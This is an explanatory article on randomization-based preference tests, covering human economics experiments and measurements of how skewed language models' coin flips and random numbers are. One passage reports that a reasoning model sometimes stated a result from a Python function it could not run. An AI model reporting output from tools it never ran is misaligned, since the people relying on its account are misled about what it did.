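# Can Language Models Randomize, and What Does That Mean for Preference Tests Based on Randomization?

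## What is a randomization-based preference test?

A randomization-based preference test is an experiment that treats a subject's use of chance as evidence about what the subject prefers. Economists designed such tests for people, and researchers now put similar questions to language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

In the simplest case, a woman trained as both a lawyer and a clarinettist has job offers from a law firm and an orchestra. (The two careers come from a 1986 example by the philosopher Joseph Raz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses.) She can accept either offer or let a coin toss decide. If she chooses the coin, an observer would like to know what that reveals about how she ranks the two jobs.

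### Preference, indifference and incomparability

The usual definitions build on a single relation, "at least as preferred as". The woman prefers the firm if she ranks it at least as high as the orchestra and does not rank the orchestra at least as high as the firm. She is indifferent if the relation holds in both directions, which means she ranks the two jobs exactly equal. If it holds in neither direction, the jobs are incomparable for her. An agent has complete preferences if no two options are incomparable for it. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the axioms of decision theory, uses these definitions, with the term "preferential gap" for incomparability. Completeness is the first of the four axioms in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem on expected utility, so an agent with even one incomparable pair is not an expected-utility maximizer under that theorem.

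The essay argues that even if reliably taking the firm shows that a woman prefers it, tossing a coin, or taking the firm on some days and the orchestra on others, doesn't show that she is indifferent. An agent can lack a preference in two ways. She may toss the coin because the offers are exactly level, or because she has no idea how to weigh law against music and the Friday deadline is close.

Sweetening one option, for example by having the firm add $500 to the salary, separates the two cases. If she was indifferent, even a small raise decides the choice, because anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other. If the jobs were incomparable, she may still be unable to choose. Ruth Chang named this reasoning the small improvement argument, but versions of it for preferences are older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted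 at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) describes a case with an improved version of each option. He prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between A+ and B, or between A and B+.

Sweetening gives stronger evidence against indifference than for it. Someone who is indifferent between two options will prefer either one if it is improved at all, while someone who finds them incomparable may stay undecided after a small improvement and choose only after a larger one. So if adding $500 leaves the woman undecided, and she does want the money, she was not indifferent. If the $500 decides the matter, she may have been indifferent, or she may have found the options incomparable but close enough that $500 was sufficient and $50 would not have been. The experimenter would learn almost nothing by adding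 $100,000, because that would probably decide the matter in either case.

Philosophers also disagree about what a failed sweetening shows. On one view, the options have a ranking that the chooser does not know. Others, including John Broome, argue that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, so it is indeterminate which job is better. Chang holds that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. These disputes are mostly about the value of the careers, which can differ from a person's preferences. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, two careers are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one, and a person choosing between them may well have a definite preference. The first view poses the biggest problem for an experimenter, because a subject who merely lacks information about the jobs can behave just like one who cannot compare them.

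### Four ways to bring in chance

The oldest design is the repeated-choice test. The experimenter asks the same question many times, often with other questions in between, and counts the answers. The experimenter gives the subject no source of chance, so any variation in her answers comes from within her. Twenty answers out of twenty for the firm suggest that she prefers it, and an even split suggests that she has no preference.

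The even split is hard to interpret. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, distinguish three explanations: the preference changes from one occasion to the next, the subject has a stable preference but makes mistakes, or the subject randomizes deliberately. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, define a preference as an attraction that stays the same over a reasonable span of time and through irrelevant changes in the situation. By that definition, wavering counts against completeness. They concede that a complete preference with occasional random mistakes would look much the same, and they give more weight to answers that shift systematically with how a question is asked. In one study they cite, 48% of subjects who chose between two beach clean-up programs chose the more expensive and more thorough one.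 When the experimenters asked other subjects for the value that would make the two programs equally attractive, only 12% of the answers implied a preference for that program.

Researchers most readily apply this form to models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports asking seven models repeated pairwise questions on topics from city populations to the quality of jokes. Changes to the order and labels of the options are irrelevant in Cailloux and Destercke's sense, so careful experimenters counterbalance by showing the options in every order and under every label, which makes these effects cancel on average. Counterbalancing can itself produce an even split. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes models that always answer "A", whichever option has that label. Each option then wins half the time across both orders, and the paper interprets this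 as the models' way of expressing indifference. That interpretation may be right, but the 50–50 split in such a case involves no chance.

An experimenter can also ask a language model directly for a random choice: "Heads is the firm, tails is the orchestra. Flip a coin and tell me how it lands." If the model answers in its own text, with no outside source of chance, the model itself determines the result. Since the request was for even odds, an experimenter who sees the firm come up much more than half the time may suspect a hidden preference for the firm.

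A coin option adds a third answer, "flip a coin", to the choice between two jobs. If the subject picks it, the experimenter makes the toss (or nobody does, if the question is hypothetical), so the subject does not have to randomize. The experimenter infers that the subject has no strict preference for either job. A small charge for the coin helps separate indifference from other reasons for choosing it, because an indifferent person has no reason to pay, and some people in economic experiments do pay. Even then, the conclusion depends on a theory of choice. Agranov and Ortoleva point out that someone with complete preferences who maximizes expected utility never strictly prefers to randomize, but people may depart from expected utility and still have complete preferences. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) accordingly lists hedging as a source of deliberate randomization,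 alongside indifference and incomplete preferences.

Leaving out the third answer also turns neutral answers into apparent preferences. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of picking a side, and the share of these neutral answers on questions about stated preferences ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. A coin option lets the subject decline to pick a side, but it doesn't distinguish "equal" from "depends", which is what sweetening is for.

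In a binding lottery, the experimenter runs a random draw whose result the subject cannot change. This matters because a person who tosses her own coin can always toss it again. The woman might state odds of 70% for the firm and 30% for the orchestra, and the experimenter then draws a number and holds her to the outcome. Or she might answer the same question several times, knowing that a random draw will pick the one answer that counts. Either way, she sets the odds. If she sets them strictly between 0 and 100%, that is evidence that she wanted a mixture, or at least did not mind one.

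### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. A separate program, the sampler, then draws one token according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

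Take a prompt at which only two tokens have any real chance, "heads" with logit h and "tails" with logit t. The probability of heads is

p(heads) = e^(h/T) / (e^(h/T) + e^(t/T)).

T is the temperature, a sampler setting that divides the logits before the softmax (*The Randomness Floor*, 2026). If h exceeds t by 1, the probability of heads is about 73% at temperature 1, 62% at temperature 2, and 88% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the sampler takes the top token every time. No temperature setting changes which of the two tokens is more likely.

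Samplers often cut off unlikely tokens too. A common rule, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 95%. If heads has a probability of 97%, this rule removes tails, and the model always answers heads. For this reason, Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, insists on separating the distribution the model assigns from the sampler's changes to it, since a tally of answers mixes the two. Experimenters cannot always control the sampler. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests to many companies' models, warns that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature users set.

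The sampler is a genuine source of chance for these purposes. Software random number generators are deterministic, but the model has no access to their state, and their output is very even. When Ansari ran an ordinary seeded generator through the same analysis as the models, its 200,000 draws were almost perfectly uniform. If h equals t, the formula gives exactly 50% at every temperature above zero, so the sampling process allows a language model to flip a fair coin by giving two tokens equal probability. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Chance then enters at every token of the reasoning as well, so the answer may be mostly determined before the model reaches it.

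The results also depend on whether the model can see its earlier answers. Ansari notes that a model defines exactly one probability distribution for a fixed prompt with no conversation history. Asking the same question in a hundred fresh conversations therefore gives a hundred independent draws from that distribution, and the model cannot balance its choices because it has no record of having picked the firm last time. In a single running conversation, each earlier answer becomes part of the prompt and changes the odds for the next, so the model can alternate between the firm and the orchestra and reach a perfect 50–50 split without any randomness. A running conversation resembles an experiment in which a person knows that the same question will come up twenty times in a row. A series of fresh conversations has no good human counterpart, because people remember their earlier answers.

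The logits come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, which yields a base model. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, stress that a base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training, which usually has several stages, then teaches the model to follow instructions. The developers of OLMo-2, a model with a fully public training record, trained it first on examples of good answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Training changes the logits but not the sampler, so if a chat model's coin flips are biased at temperature 1 with no cut-off, the cause is the probabilities the model assigns.

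### Choosing the coin and flipping it

Choosing to have a coin flipped and flipping it fairly are different abilities, and a language model may have only one of them. The question is how much an experimenter can learn about a model's preferences from a test that relies on an ability the model may lack.

Suppose a model has no preference between the firm and the orchestra and would leave the choice to chance. If the test offers a coin flip as an option, the model can choose it with probability 1, so it doesn't need to randomize. In a binding lottery, the model states the odds it wants and the experimenter's device makes the draw. But if the model has to make the draw itself, it must give the tokens for the two options equal logits, and models often fail to do this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that OpenAI's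 GPT-4o gave heads in 85% of its coin flips. If heads had stood for the firm, an observer could easily have mistaken this bias for a preference for the firm.

The repeated-choice test has the same weakness, which is easier to miss because the model isn't asked to flip a coin. In fresh conversations with fixed wording, a model without a preference will split its answers evenly only if it assigns even odds to the options, so it has to be able to randomize fairly to look undecided. Conversely, a model could flip a fair coin on request and still never choose "flip a coin" when offered it, either because it prefers one of the jobs or because post-training has taught it to give a definite answer.

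## What does a person's choice to randomize reveal?

Economists developed these tests on people, but it is still unclear why people choose to randomize. Choosing a coin flip would reveal incomplete preferences if people did it only when they could not rank the options. Many people do randomize on purpose, but some of their reasons are compatible with complete preferences, and few experimental designs rule those reasons out.

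### The same question, far apart and in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015; journal version 2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 undergraduates choose between pairs of lotteries. Each lottery paid one of four amounts with equal probability, at 20 tokens to the dollar. In four of the ten questions, which they call hard, neither lottery was the obvious choice. In the other six, one lottery was clearly better. One hard question offered a choice between a lottery paying 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and one paying 16, 16, 94 or 94.

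In the first part, subjects saw each question four times, spread over 40 rounds, without being told that questions would repeat. On one of those four occasions, they could also choose to have the computer flip a fair coin between the two lotteries, with one token (five cents) deducted from their winnings. In a later part, subjects answered seven of the questions three times in a row and knew beforehand that they would. Only one of these rounds, drawn at random, counted for payment, so subjects could not build a portfolio by spreading their answers over several paid rounds.

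When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of subjects changed their answer to at least one question, compared with 71% when the repetitions came in a row. Almost all of these changes were on the hard questions.

The result for questions repeated in a row is more telling, because someone whose tastes drift with her mood could answer differently later in the session but has little reason to change her answer to a question she saw a few seconds ago. Subjects spent a median of seven seconds on a hard question the first time and two seconds on each repeat, about as long as it takes to move the mouse, so they were probably not thinking it through again. In a final questionnaire, 41 of the 52 subjects who had varied their answers in a row said they had done so deliberately. Six said they had changed their minds, and one said the options were equally good. Around 70% of the deliberate group mentioned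 hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the lotteries. These explanations were unpaid and given after the fact, and people may make their reasons sound neater than they were. Agranov and Ortoleva also concede that their data cannot rule out tastes that change with every question, even between identical ones.

Indifference explains the results poorly. If subjects randomized only when indifferent, they should do so rarely, and only between lotteries of nearly equal value. But they varied their answers often, and the difference in expected utility between two lotteries did little to predict when. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the persistent variation and found that task difficulty did not explain it. People randomized when salient attributes of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of the extreme outcomes, conflicted.

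Far fewer people paid for the coin. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, 29% of subjects did so at least once. The share was 24% on a hard question, 8% on an easy one, and 4% when one lottery paid at least as much as the other however the die fell. Nobody has a good reason to pay for a coin in the last case, so the 4% is a rough estimate of how many people choose the coin by mistake. The share who paid may understate how many people wanted to randomize, because subjects could vary their own answers instead of buying a coin.

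### Two options on two yardsticks

An example shows what a paid coin flip can and cannot reveal. Suppose the woman with two job offers scores each job on two measures, for example security and enjoyment. The law firm is A = (10, 4) and the orchestra is B = (4, 10). A fair coin flip between them has an expected score of (7, 7). Paying a fee of c for the flip lowers both scores by c, to (7 − c, 7 − c).

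Suppose first that the jobs are incomparable for her because each scores higher on a different yardstick. She ranks one option above another only if it scores at least as high on both yardsticks and higher on one. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) describes two standard theories, of which this rule is a simple version. In Robert Aumann's, a person has many utility functions and prefers one gamble to another only if all of them rank it higher. In Truman Bewley's, she has many probability estimates and prefers one gamble to another only if it is better under all of them. With a fee of c, the coin scores 7 − c on both yardsticks. That is always below the firm's 10 for security, but it is above the firm's 4 for enjoyment as long as c is below 3. By symmetry, the same holds against the orchestra. So for any fee below 3, she can't rank the coin against either job, and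 her preferences allow her to pay for it but don't require her to. At a fee of 3, the coin scores 4 on both yardsticks. Each job scores at least as high on both and higher on one, so she refuses.

An expected-utility maximizer combines the two scores into one number with fixed weights. If she is indifferent between the jobs, the weights are equal, each job is worth 7, and flipping a coin for a fee of c is worth 7 − c. She is therefore indifferent to a free coin and refuses to pay any fee. If the weights are unequal, she prefers one job, which is worth more than 7, so she doesn't want even a free coin.

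Now suppose she judges every option by its worse score. Her preferences are complete, because she can always compare two options' worse scores. The firm and the orchestra are each worth 4 to her, so she is indifferent between them. But the coin is worth 7 − c, so she will pay up to 3 for it. She is hedging, like an investor who holds two assets that do well in different years. Agranov and Ortoleva explain their results with a similar model of cautious choice, in which a person evaluates a lottery under several utility functions and goes by the lowest resulting value. The hedge depends on judging the gamble before the toss. Afterwards she has one job or the other, with a worse score of 4 − c, and if she applied her rule to that result, the coin would be worthless to her.

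A person who pays for a coin flip to decide between two jobs is not an indifferent expected-utility maximizer. She may be unable to rank the jobs, or she may have a complete ranking and want to hedge. An experimenter who sees only the payment can't tell which.

Sweetening one option can distinguish the two. Suppose we raise both of the firm's scores by 1, to (11, 5), and ask her to pick a job without a coin. The expected-utility maximizer who was indifferent now takes the firm, because it averages 8 and the orchestra averages 7. The worst-score agent also takes the firm, because its lower score is 5 and the orchestra's is 4. For the agent with incomparable options, the firm is still better on security and worse on enjoyment, so she may take either job. If she takes the orchestra or says she still can't decide, that is evidence of incomparability, but taking the firm is consistent with all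 three.

The sweetening has to raise both of the firm's scores. If it raises only security, to (11, 4), the firm's worse score stays at 4, and the worst-score agent remains indifferent. She may then pick the orchestra and look like someone with incomplete preferences. The coin also has to be unavailable, because a coin between the sweetened firm and the orchestra is worth (7.5, 7.5), which a worst-score agent prefers to either job.

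Redesigning the menu can't stop a hedger from tossing a coin in her head. She then gets the same (7.5, 7.5) without any coin option, and she picks the orchestra half the time despite the sweetening. Sweetening therefore separates hedging from incomparability only if the hedger doesn't randomize privately. Some subjects changed their answers when asked the same question three times in a row, which suggests that many people do randomize this way.

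### How wide is the range?

In a price list, an experimenter repeatedly sweetens one of two options. The standard form pairs a fixed option, such as a lottery that pays $20 or nothing with equal chances, with a sure amount that rises from row to row. The subject picks one option in each row, and the row where she switches shows roughly what the lottery is worth to her.

In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva changed only how subjects answered each row, having them enter a whole number from 0 to 10 that set the probability of getting each option. Entering 0 or 10 gave one option for certain, while 3 gave a 30% chance of one and a 70% chance of the other. An expected-utility maximizer mixes (enters a number from 1 to 9) in at most one row, the one where she is exactly indifferent, because the sure amount is higher in the next row and she then prefers it. Agranov and Ortoleva therefore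 count a subject as having a range only if she mixes in more than one row.

Of the 148 students analysed, 72% had a range on the $20 lottery. On average, it ran from $5.30 to $11.90 and covered about nine of the 19 rows. Only 21% had no range on any of the three lists. If we count only rows where a student gave each side at least a 40% chance, 53% still had a range on the $20 lottery, from $8.30 to $10.90 on average.

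These results are hard to explain as indifference or noise. Someone who is careless near a tie should give mixed answers close to the tie and more consistent ones as the gap in value grows. These subjects mixed over wide ranges of money, and their numbers moved in a coherent order down the list. Of those with a range on this list, 73% extended it above $10, which is odd for people who dislike risk because they were mixing between the $20 lottery and sure amounts greater than its average value of $10.

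However, the width of the range does not show whether people were hedging or could not compare, because a mixture was available in every row. In the two-yardstick example, suppose the experimenter sweetens both of the firm's scores by 1 per row and offers a free coin flip in each row. The agent who can't compare stays undecided until the sweetening reaches 6, when the firm is (16, 10) and matches the orchestra on the orchestra's stronger yardstick. The worst-score agent also prefers the coin flip until then, when the flip is worth (10, 10) and the firm's worse score is also 10. The range is therefore the same length under either explanation.

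The experiment counts against one account of hedging, the cautious model. That model rules out mixing a lottery with a sure amount of money, but most subjects did this on the $20 list. Other complete preferences allow it, though Agranov and Ortoleva note that these preferences would have to favour mixtures strongly, since people generally dislike gambles over gambles.

The same students also filled in standard price lists, with no option to mix. Of the 51 who switched back and forth between the two sides at least once, 45 mixed over a range of rows when they were allowed to. Experimenters usually discard such back-and-forth answers as confusion. Agranov and Ortoleva suggest that some of these subjects were randomizing in their heads, row by row, which would undermine a sweetening test.

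### Unknown odds

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, looked for a pattern of choices that complete preferences could not easily produce. Subjects picked a winning colour, red or black. Then, in each of 21 rows, they chose which of two urns to draw a ball from, with a prize of €15 for a ball of their colour. The first urn's contents were known and went from 100 red balls in the first row to 100 black balls in the last, in steps of five. The second urn held 100 balls in a mixture that only one outside colleague knew. In any row, subjects could instead tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device then chose for them.

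If a subject has a single estimate of the chance of winning from the unknown urn, the two urns are equally good in at most one row, so she should tick the middle option at most once. Several prominent theories of caution about unknown odds predict the same, because they also reduce the unknown urn to one value. About half of the subjects ticked the middle option in several rows. We would expect this if they held a range of estimates and could rank the urns only when every estimate agreed.

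To check for carelessness, Cettolin and Riedl ran a version that replaced the unknown urn with a safe payment, and hardly anyone ticked the middle option more than once. In another version they raised the prize on the unknown urn, and many subjects still ticked the middle option repeatedly. In the published article, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), they again report that about half of the subjects made choices that fit incomplete preferences, and they rule out mistakes and a distorted sense of probability as explanations.

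Hardly anyone randomized repeatedly in the version with a safe payment, but 72% did in the $20 price list, which is a similar test. The wording may account for part of the gap, since "I am indifferent" is a strong claim for someone who is merely unsure, while she can enter a 4 or a 6 without claiming anything. In their overview of the field, Agranov and Ortoleva report that when Yudistira Permana offered "I am not sure what to choose" on a price list, with a random draw as the consequence, subjects chose it less than 10% of the time. They also take this as a sign that wording matters. Rates of randomizing from different experiments are therefore poor estimates of how common incomplete preferences are.

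Hedging could still explain the urn results. Halevy and colleagues point out that more general models of complete preferences, in which people dislike unknown odds, can also produce several undecided rows. They describe how Cettolin and Riedl addressed this in a second part of the published experiment by measuring what subjects would pay to randomize. In the example of the two jobs, a hedger strictly gains from the coin, so she should pay at least a little for it. An expected-utility maximizer who is indifferent won't pay, but she takes a free coin in one row at most. Someone who takes the free coin in many rows and refuses every fee fits neither description, so in this design her refusal to pay counts as evidence of incomplete preferences. The inference would fail for a hedger whose gain is smaller than the smallest fee, or who thinks paying for a coin is silly.

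Halevy and colleagues built a stricter test. Subjects bet on which of two shapes was larger, so they all wanted to win the prize and differed only in how sure they were. For each of the two possible bets, a subject stated what chance of winning the same prize would be as good as the bet, giving either a single number or an interval. If a lottery's chance of winning fell inside her interval, the experimenter's random device gave her the bet or the lottery with equal probability. She could also mix between the two bets. An expected-utility maximizer gives two single numbers that sum to 1, and mixes only if both are 0.5. Someone who judges each bet by its worst plausible odds also gives single numbers, which may sum to less than 1. Halevy and colleagues prove that certain combinations of answers conflict even with very broad families of complete preferences that favour hedging. One such combination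 is an interval from 0.45 to 0.55 for both bets together with an even mixture between them.

Many of the choices fitted plain expected utility. Those that didn't often failed to fit the broad families of models too, though many subjects made such choices in only some of their decisions. This is the best evidence among these experiments that part of human randomizing comes from an inability to rank, because the design attributes choices to hedging wherever possible. But the evidence concerns uncertainty about facts, and the woman with two job offers may know all the facts and still be unable to decide.

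### Stating incompleteness without a coin

In an online experiment by Nielsen and Rigotti, 639 people compared pairs of gambles without any option to randomize. The payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day on a future date would be a verb. Each subject could rank one gamble higher, rank the two the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". Subjects were not paid directly for these answers. Instead, an algorithm used them to estimate each subject's tastes and picked a gamble for her in a comparison she had never seen. The estimate excluded "I don't know" answers, so subjects had no reason to guess, and a taste for coin flips gave them no reason to choose that answer.

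Thirty-nine percent of the subjects chose "I don't know" at least once, but only in about 7% of their comparisons, or about 3% of all comparisons. Exact ties were slightly more common, at about 4.5%. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share of people who used "I don't know" rose to 76%.

These numbers are far smaller than the ranges on the price lists, where subjects who randomized on the $20 lottery did so in about half the rows. The tasks differ, but both involve simple gambles for a few dollars, and the gap suggests that much of the randomizing on price lists does not come from people recognizing that they cannot rank the options.

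Nielsen and Rigotti think that people's preferences can also be incomplete without their knowing it. When the same subjects faced the same comparisons again with only two answers allowed, 95% of them reversed a strict preference at least once. Ordinary slips could produce one reversal in some fifty comparisons. But reversals were most common on the questions that other people marked "I don't know". This supports Nielsen and Rigotti's view, though slips would presumably also be more frequent on questions people find difficult.

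They also tested whether the difficulty came from not knowing the odds. Of the subjects who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% used "I don't know", compared with 36% of those who were sure. When the experimenters told people the probability, the share using "I don't know" stayed the same. In the urn experiment, by contrast, repeated use of the random device almost disappeared once subjects knew the odds. Perhaps some urn subjects were hedging, using the device partly to avoid the unknown odds, which an "I don't know" answer wouldn't let them do.

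Halevy and colleagues object that a subject might gain from misreporting under this method, since she doesn't know how the algorithm works. They add that someone who strictly prefers a mixture to either gamble has no way to convey that to the algorithm. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that the method doesn't rule out misreporting under every possible belief about the algorithm, but they ran two quite different algorithms and got the same pattern of answers.

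In an older approach, a 2006 working paper by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, subjects postponed decisions between gambles and sure amounts to a later session, even at a small cost, which they took as a sign of true indecisiveness. Cettolin and Riedl reply that this conclusion requires an extra assumption, that people who can't rank two options value flexibility. A person with complete preferences may also postpone because she expects to learn something before the later session. Coin-flip tests need an extra assumption too, because being unable to compare two options doesn't by definition mean wanting chance to decide. In a model by Edi Karni, which Halevy and colleagues discuss, a person who can't compare two options acts on a random impulse, so her choices look random to an observer even though she has no wish to randomize.

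### Regret and responsibility

People may also choose a coin flip so that they don't have to blame themselves. If the woman lets a coin flip decide and ends up at an orchestra that goes bankrupt, she can blame bad luck rather than her own judgment. This motive doesn't require the jobs to be equal, hard to compare or worth hedging between.

Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker proposed such a theory of responsibility aversion. According to the overview by Agranov and Ortoleva, 53% of their subjects handed the decision to a free coin flip. They also found a similar pattern in university applications, where the choice has real consequences. A German clearinghouse asked applicants to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, and only one, chosen at random, would count. In 14% of cases the rankings contradicted one another, although the applicants had no strategic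 reason for this. An applicant who submits two different rankings is in effect letting chance decide between them.

The direct evidence on motives is mixed. When Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker asked their subjects why they had randomized, only a small group gave reasons related to avoiding regret or avoiding a decision. Most gave answers that suggested they did not know how to rank the options. In the experiment with repeated lotteries, only 10% to 12% of those who had varied their answers on purpose mentioned delegating the decision. On the price lists, however, wanting the computer to decide was one of the two main reasons subjects reported, though Agranov and Ortoleva caution that subjects may have made up this reason afterwards.

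The motive seems stronger when other people are affected. Alvaro Sandroni, Sandra Ludwig and Philipp Kircher had subjects choose among €7.50 for themselves alone, €5 each for themselves and another person, and a coin flip between the two. About a third chose the coin. When both options were goods for the subject alone, 6% did. A person who wants the larger sum but doesn't want to be someone who simply took it has a reason to prefer the coin, and she may know which outcome she hopes for.

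Early results in Agranov and Ortoleva's overview complicate every explanation. Subjects who liked to randomize when they stood to gain money disliked it when they stood to lose money. If people randomized only because they could not rank the options, it is hard to see why they would dislike randomizing over losses, since two losses are no easier to compare than two gains.

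## How skewed are the random numbers and coin flips that models produce?

Researchers have asked language models for just a random number or a coin flip. No answer is better than another, so any pattern comes from how the model randomizes. Knowing these patterns helps when testing how a model chooses between options it might prefer, such as a law firm and an orchestra.

Models fail to randomize in three ways that would each distort a preference test. Their single draws are skewed, so a model without a preference can appear to have one. When a model makes several draws in one reply, each depends on the ones before it, which can make the totals look fair. The favoured answer can also change with the wording, language or format of the request, which an experimenter could mistake for a change of preference.

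### One number per request

Ansari computed the probability of each answer when a model is asked for a random integer between 1 and N, where N was 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. The study covered 18 model families, all with public weights and at most 8 billion parameters. For each integer, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of the tokens that spell it by the probability that the model then stops. Without the last factor, the probability of answering 1 could include replies that continue to 17. This method gives the model's whole distribution over the integers, with no sampling error. As a check, Ansari sampled 5,000 replies from one small model. The most common number made up 58.7% of the valid answers, against a computed 57.9%.

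Ansari scores each distribution by its total variation distance from the uniform distribution, which is half the sum, over all N integers, of the absolute difference between the model's probability and 1/N. This equals the share of probability that would have to move to other integers to make the distribution uniform. With 30 integers, a model that gives every integer equal probability scores 0, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 29/30, or about 0.967.

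In all 15 model families where Ansari could compare a base model with its instruction-tuned (post-trained) version, the tuned version was further from uniform. For N = 30, the distance from uniform rose least in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260, and most in Google's Gemma 3 4B, from 0.135 to 0.966. The tuned Gemma model answers 17 with a probability of 99.96%. By contrast, the base version of OLMo-2-7B scored 0.063, and its most likely integer had a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% under a uniform distribution.

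The base and tuned versions got different prompts. Ansari showed the base models two solved examples to continue, and began the tuned models' replies with "Answer:". That might explain a small difference, but hardly a change from nearly even to nearly constant.

For each range, the table shows the most common favourite among 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format, and the median distance from uniform.

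| Range | Most common favourite, tuned models | Combinations that share it | Median distance, tuned | Median distance, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 | 30 of 33 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 1–10 | 7 | 28 of 33 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 1–20 | 14 | 12 of 33 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 1–30 | 17 | 14 of 33 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| 1–100 | 42 | 13 of 33 | 0.84 | 0.24 |

Tuned models mostly agree on 3 and 7 for the smaller ranges, but they do not agree on the larger ones. The number a base model favors does not predict which number its tuned version will favor. Qwen3-1.7B's base model gives 17 most often, at 17.8%. After tuning, it gives 15 with a probability of 99.3% and almost never gives 17.

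The numbers that tuned models leave out are more regular. Tuned models almost never return 1 or N, whereas base models return these endpoints at roughly a third to three-fifths of the rate of other integers. Tuned models also avoid round numbers. On the range 1–100, the median base model returns the multiples of 10 between 10 and 90 at 92% of the rate expected from uniform sampling, while the median tuned model returns practically none. If an experimenter lets 1–50 stand for the law firm and 51–100 for the orchestra, the result depends on which range contains the model's favourite number, so a model that nearly always answers 42 would choose the firm nearly every time.

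These exact figures partly confirm an earlier study that counted samples. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) made the same kind of request to six models in seven languages, at three ranges and six temperatures, with 100 separate calls per combination (75,600 in all). Again, 3 was the usual answer on the range 1–5 and 7 on the range 1–10, and models largely avoided the ends of each range. Raising the temperature changed little for some models. On the range 1–100, GPT-4o-mini gave only eight different numbers in 100 calls at temperature 0.8, and two more in another 900 calls.

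The two studies disagree about which numbers models pick most often from 1–100. Coronado-Blázquez names 37, 47 and 73 as the most popular answers. In Ansari's data, those three together lead in only nine of the 33 combinations, and 42 leads in 13. Ansari writes that the earlier study does not report 42, but Coronado-Blázquez lists it among GPT-4o-mini's favourites, behind 47 and 57, so the disagreement is about how common 42 is. The studies share few models, and Ansari used only English, so neither ranking is likely to hold for models in general.

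Ansari and Coronado-Blázquez also disagree about whether people avoid round numbers as models do. Ansari compares the models with an account of human number choice by the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka, and treats the habit as having no human counterpart in that work. But Kubovy and Psotka asked mostly about single digits, so their work could hardly have revealed the habit. Coronado-Blázquez cites an informal poll of 200,000 people by a YouTube channel, in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices between 1 and 100. The poll is weak evidence, but it suggests that models resemble people more in this respect than Ansari allows.

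But the models' preferences are much stronger than people's. In the data that Kubovy and Psotka pooled, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 and Phi-4 chose 7 about 80% of the time.

Writing out reasoning first did not remove the skew in the one reasoning model that Coronado-Blázquez tested, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Its answers were among the more varied in the study, but still far from uniform. In its reasoning it proposed using dice, the current time, the digits of pi and, in more than 60% of samples, a Python function that it could not run. It sometimes reported a result from that function anyway. The number it chose in its reasoning often differed from its final answer. Ansari switched reasoning off in the models that have it, so the exact measurements don't cover answers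 given after reasoning.

Longer random answers are skewed too. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) tested six systems by repeatedly requesting a lottery ticket with six numbers out of 49. The most frequent ticket was the same for two of the systems, although almost 14 million tickets are possible. Some of the repetition may not come from the models, because a provider can store its reply to a prompt and return it when the same prompt arrives again. The study did not rule this out. The same problem could affect any experiment that counts answers from separate calls to a commercial model, but it does not affect Ansari's computed probabilities.

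### One coin flip per request

In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked six models from 2023 and 2024 to flip a fair coin at least 100 times each. At temperature 1, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 gave heads every time. GPT-3.5 gave heads 90% of the time, GPT-4 89% and Qwen 2.5 81%. People also favor heads, with about 80% starting with it when they make up a series of flips.

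Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 helped a little, lowering GPT-4's share of heads from 89% to 80%, as the softmax formula predicts. A share of 89% at temperature 1 implies that the logit for heads is about 2.1 higher than the logit for tails. Dividing 2.1 by 1.5 gives 1.4, which corresponds to 80%. By the same formula, GPT-4 would need a temperature of about 10 to reach 55%. Van Koevering and Kleinberg stopped at 1.5 because at higher temperatures the replies broke down and they could not find a coin flip in them. The formula fits less well at low temperatures. At 0.5 it predicts more than 98% heads, but GPT-4 gave 93%, perhaps because commercial services do not always sample exactly as their settings suggest.

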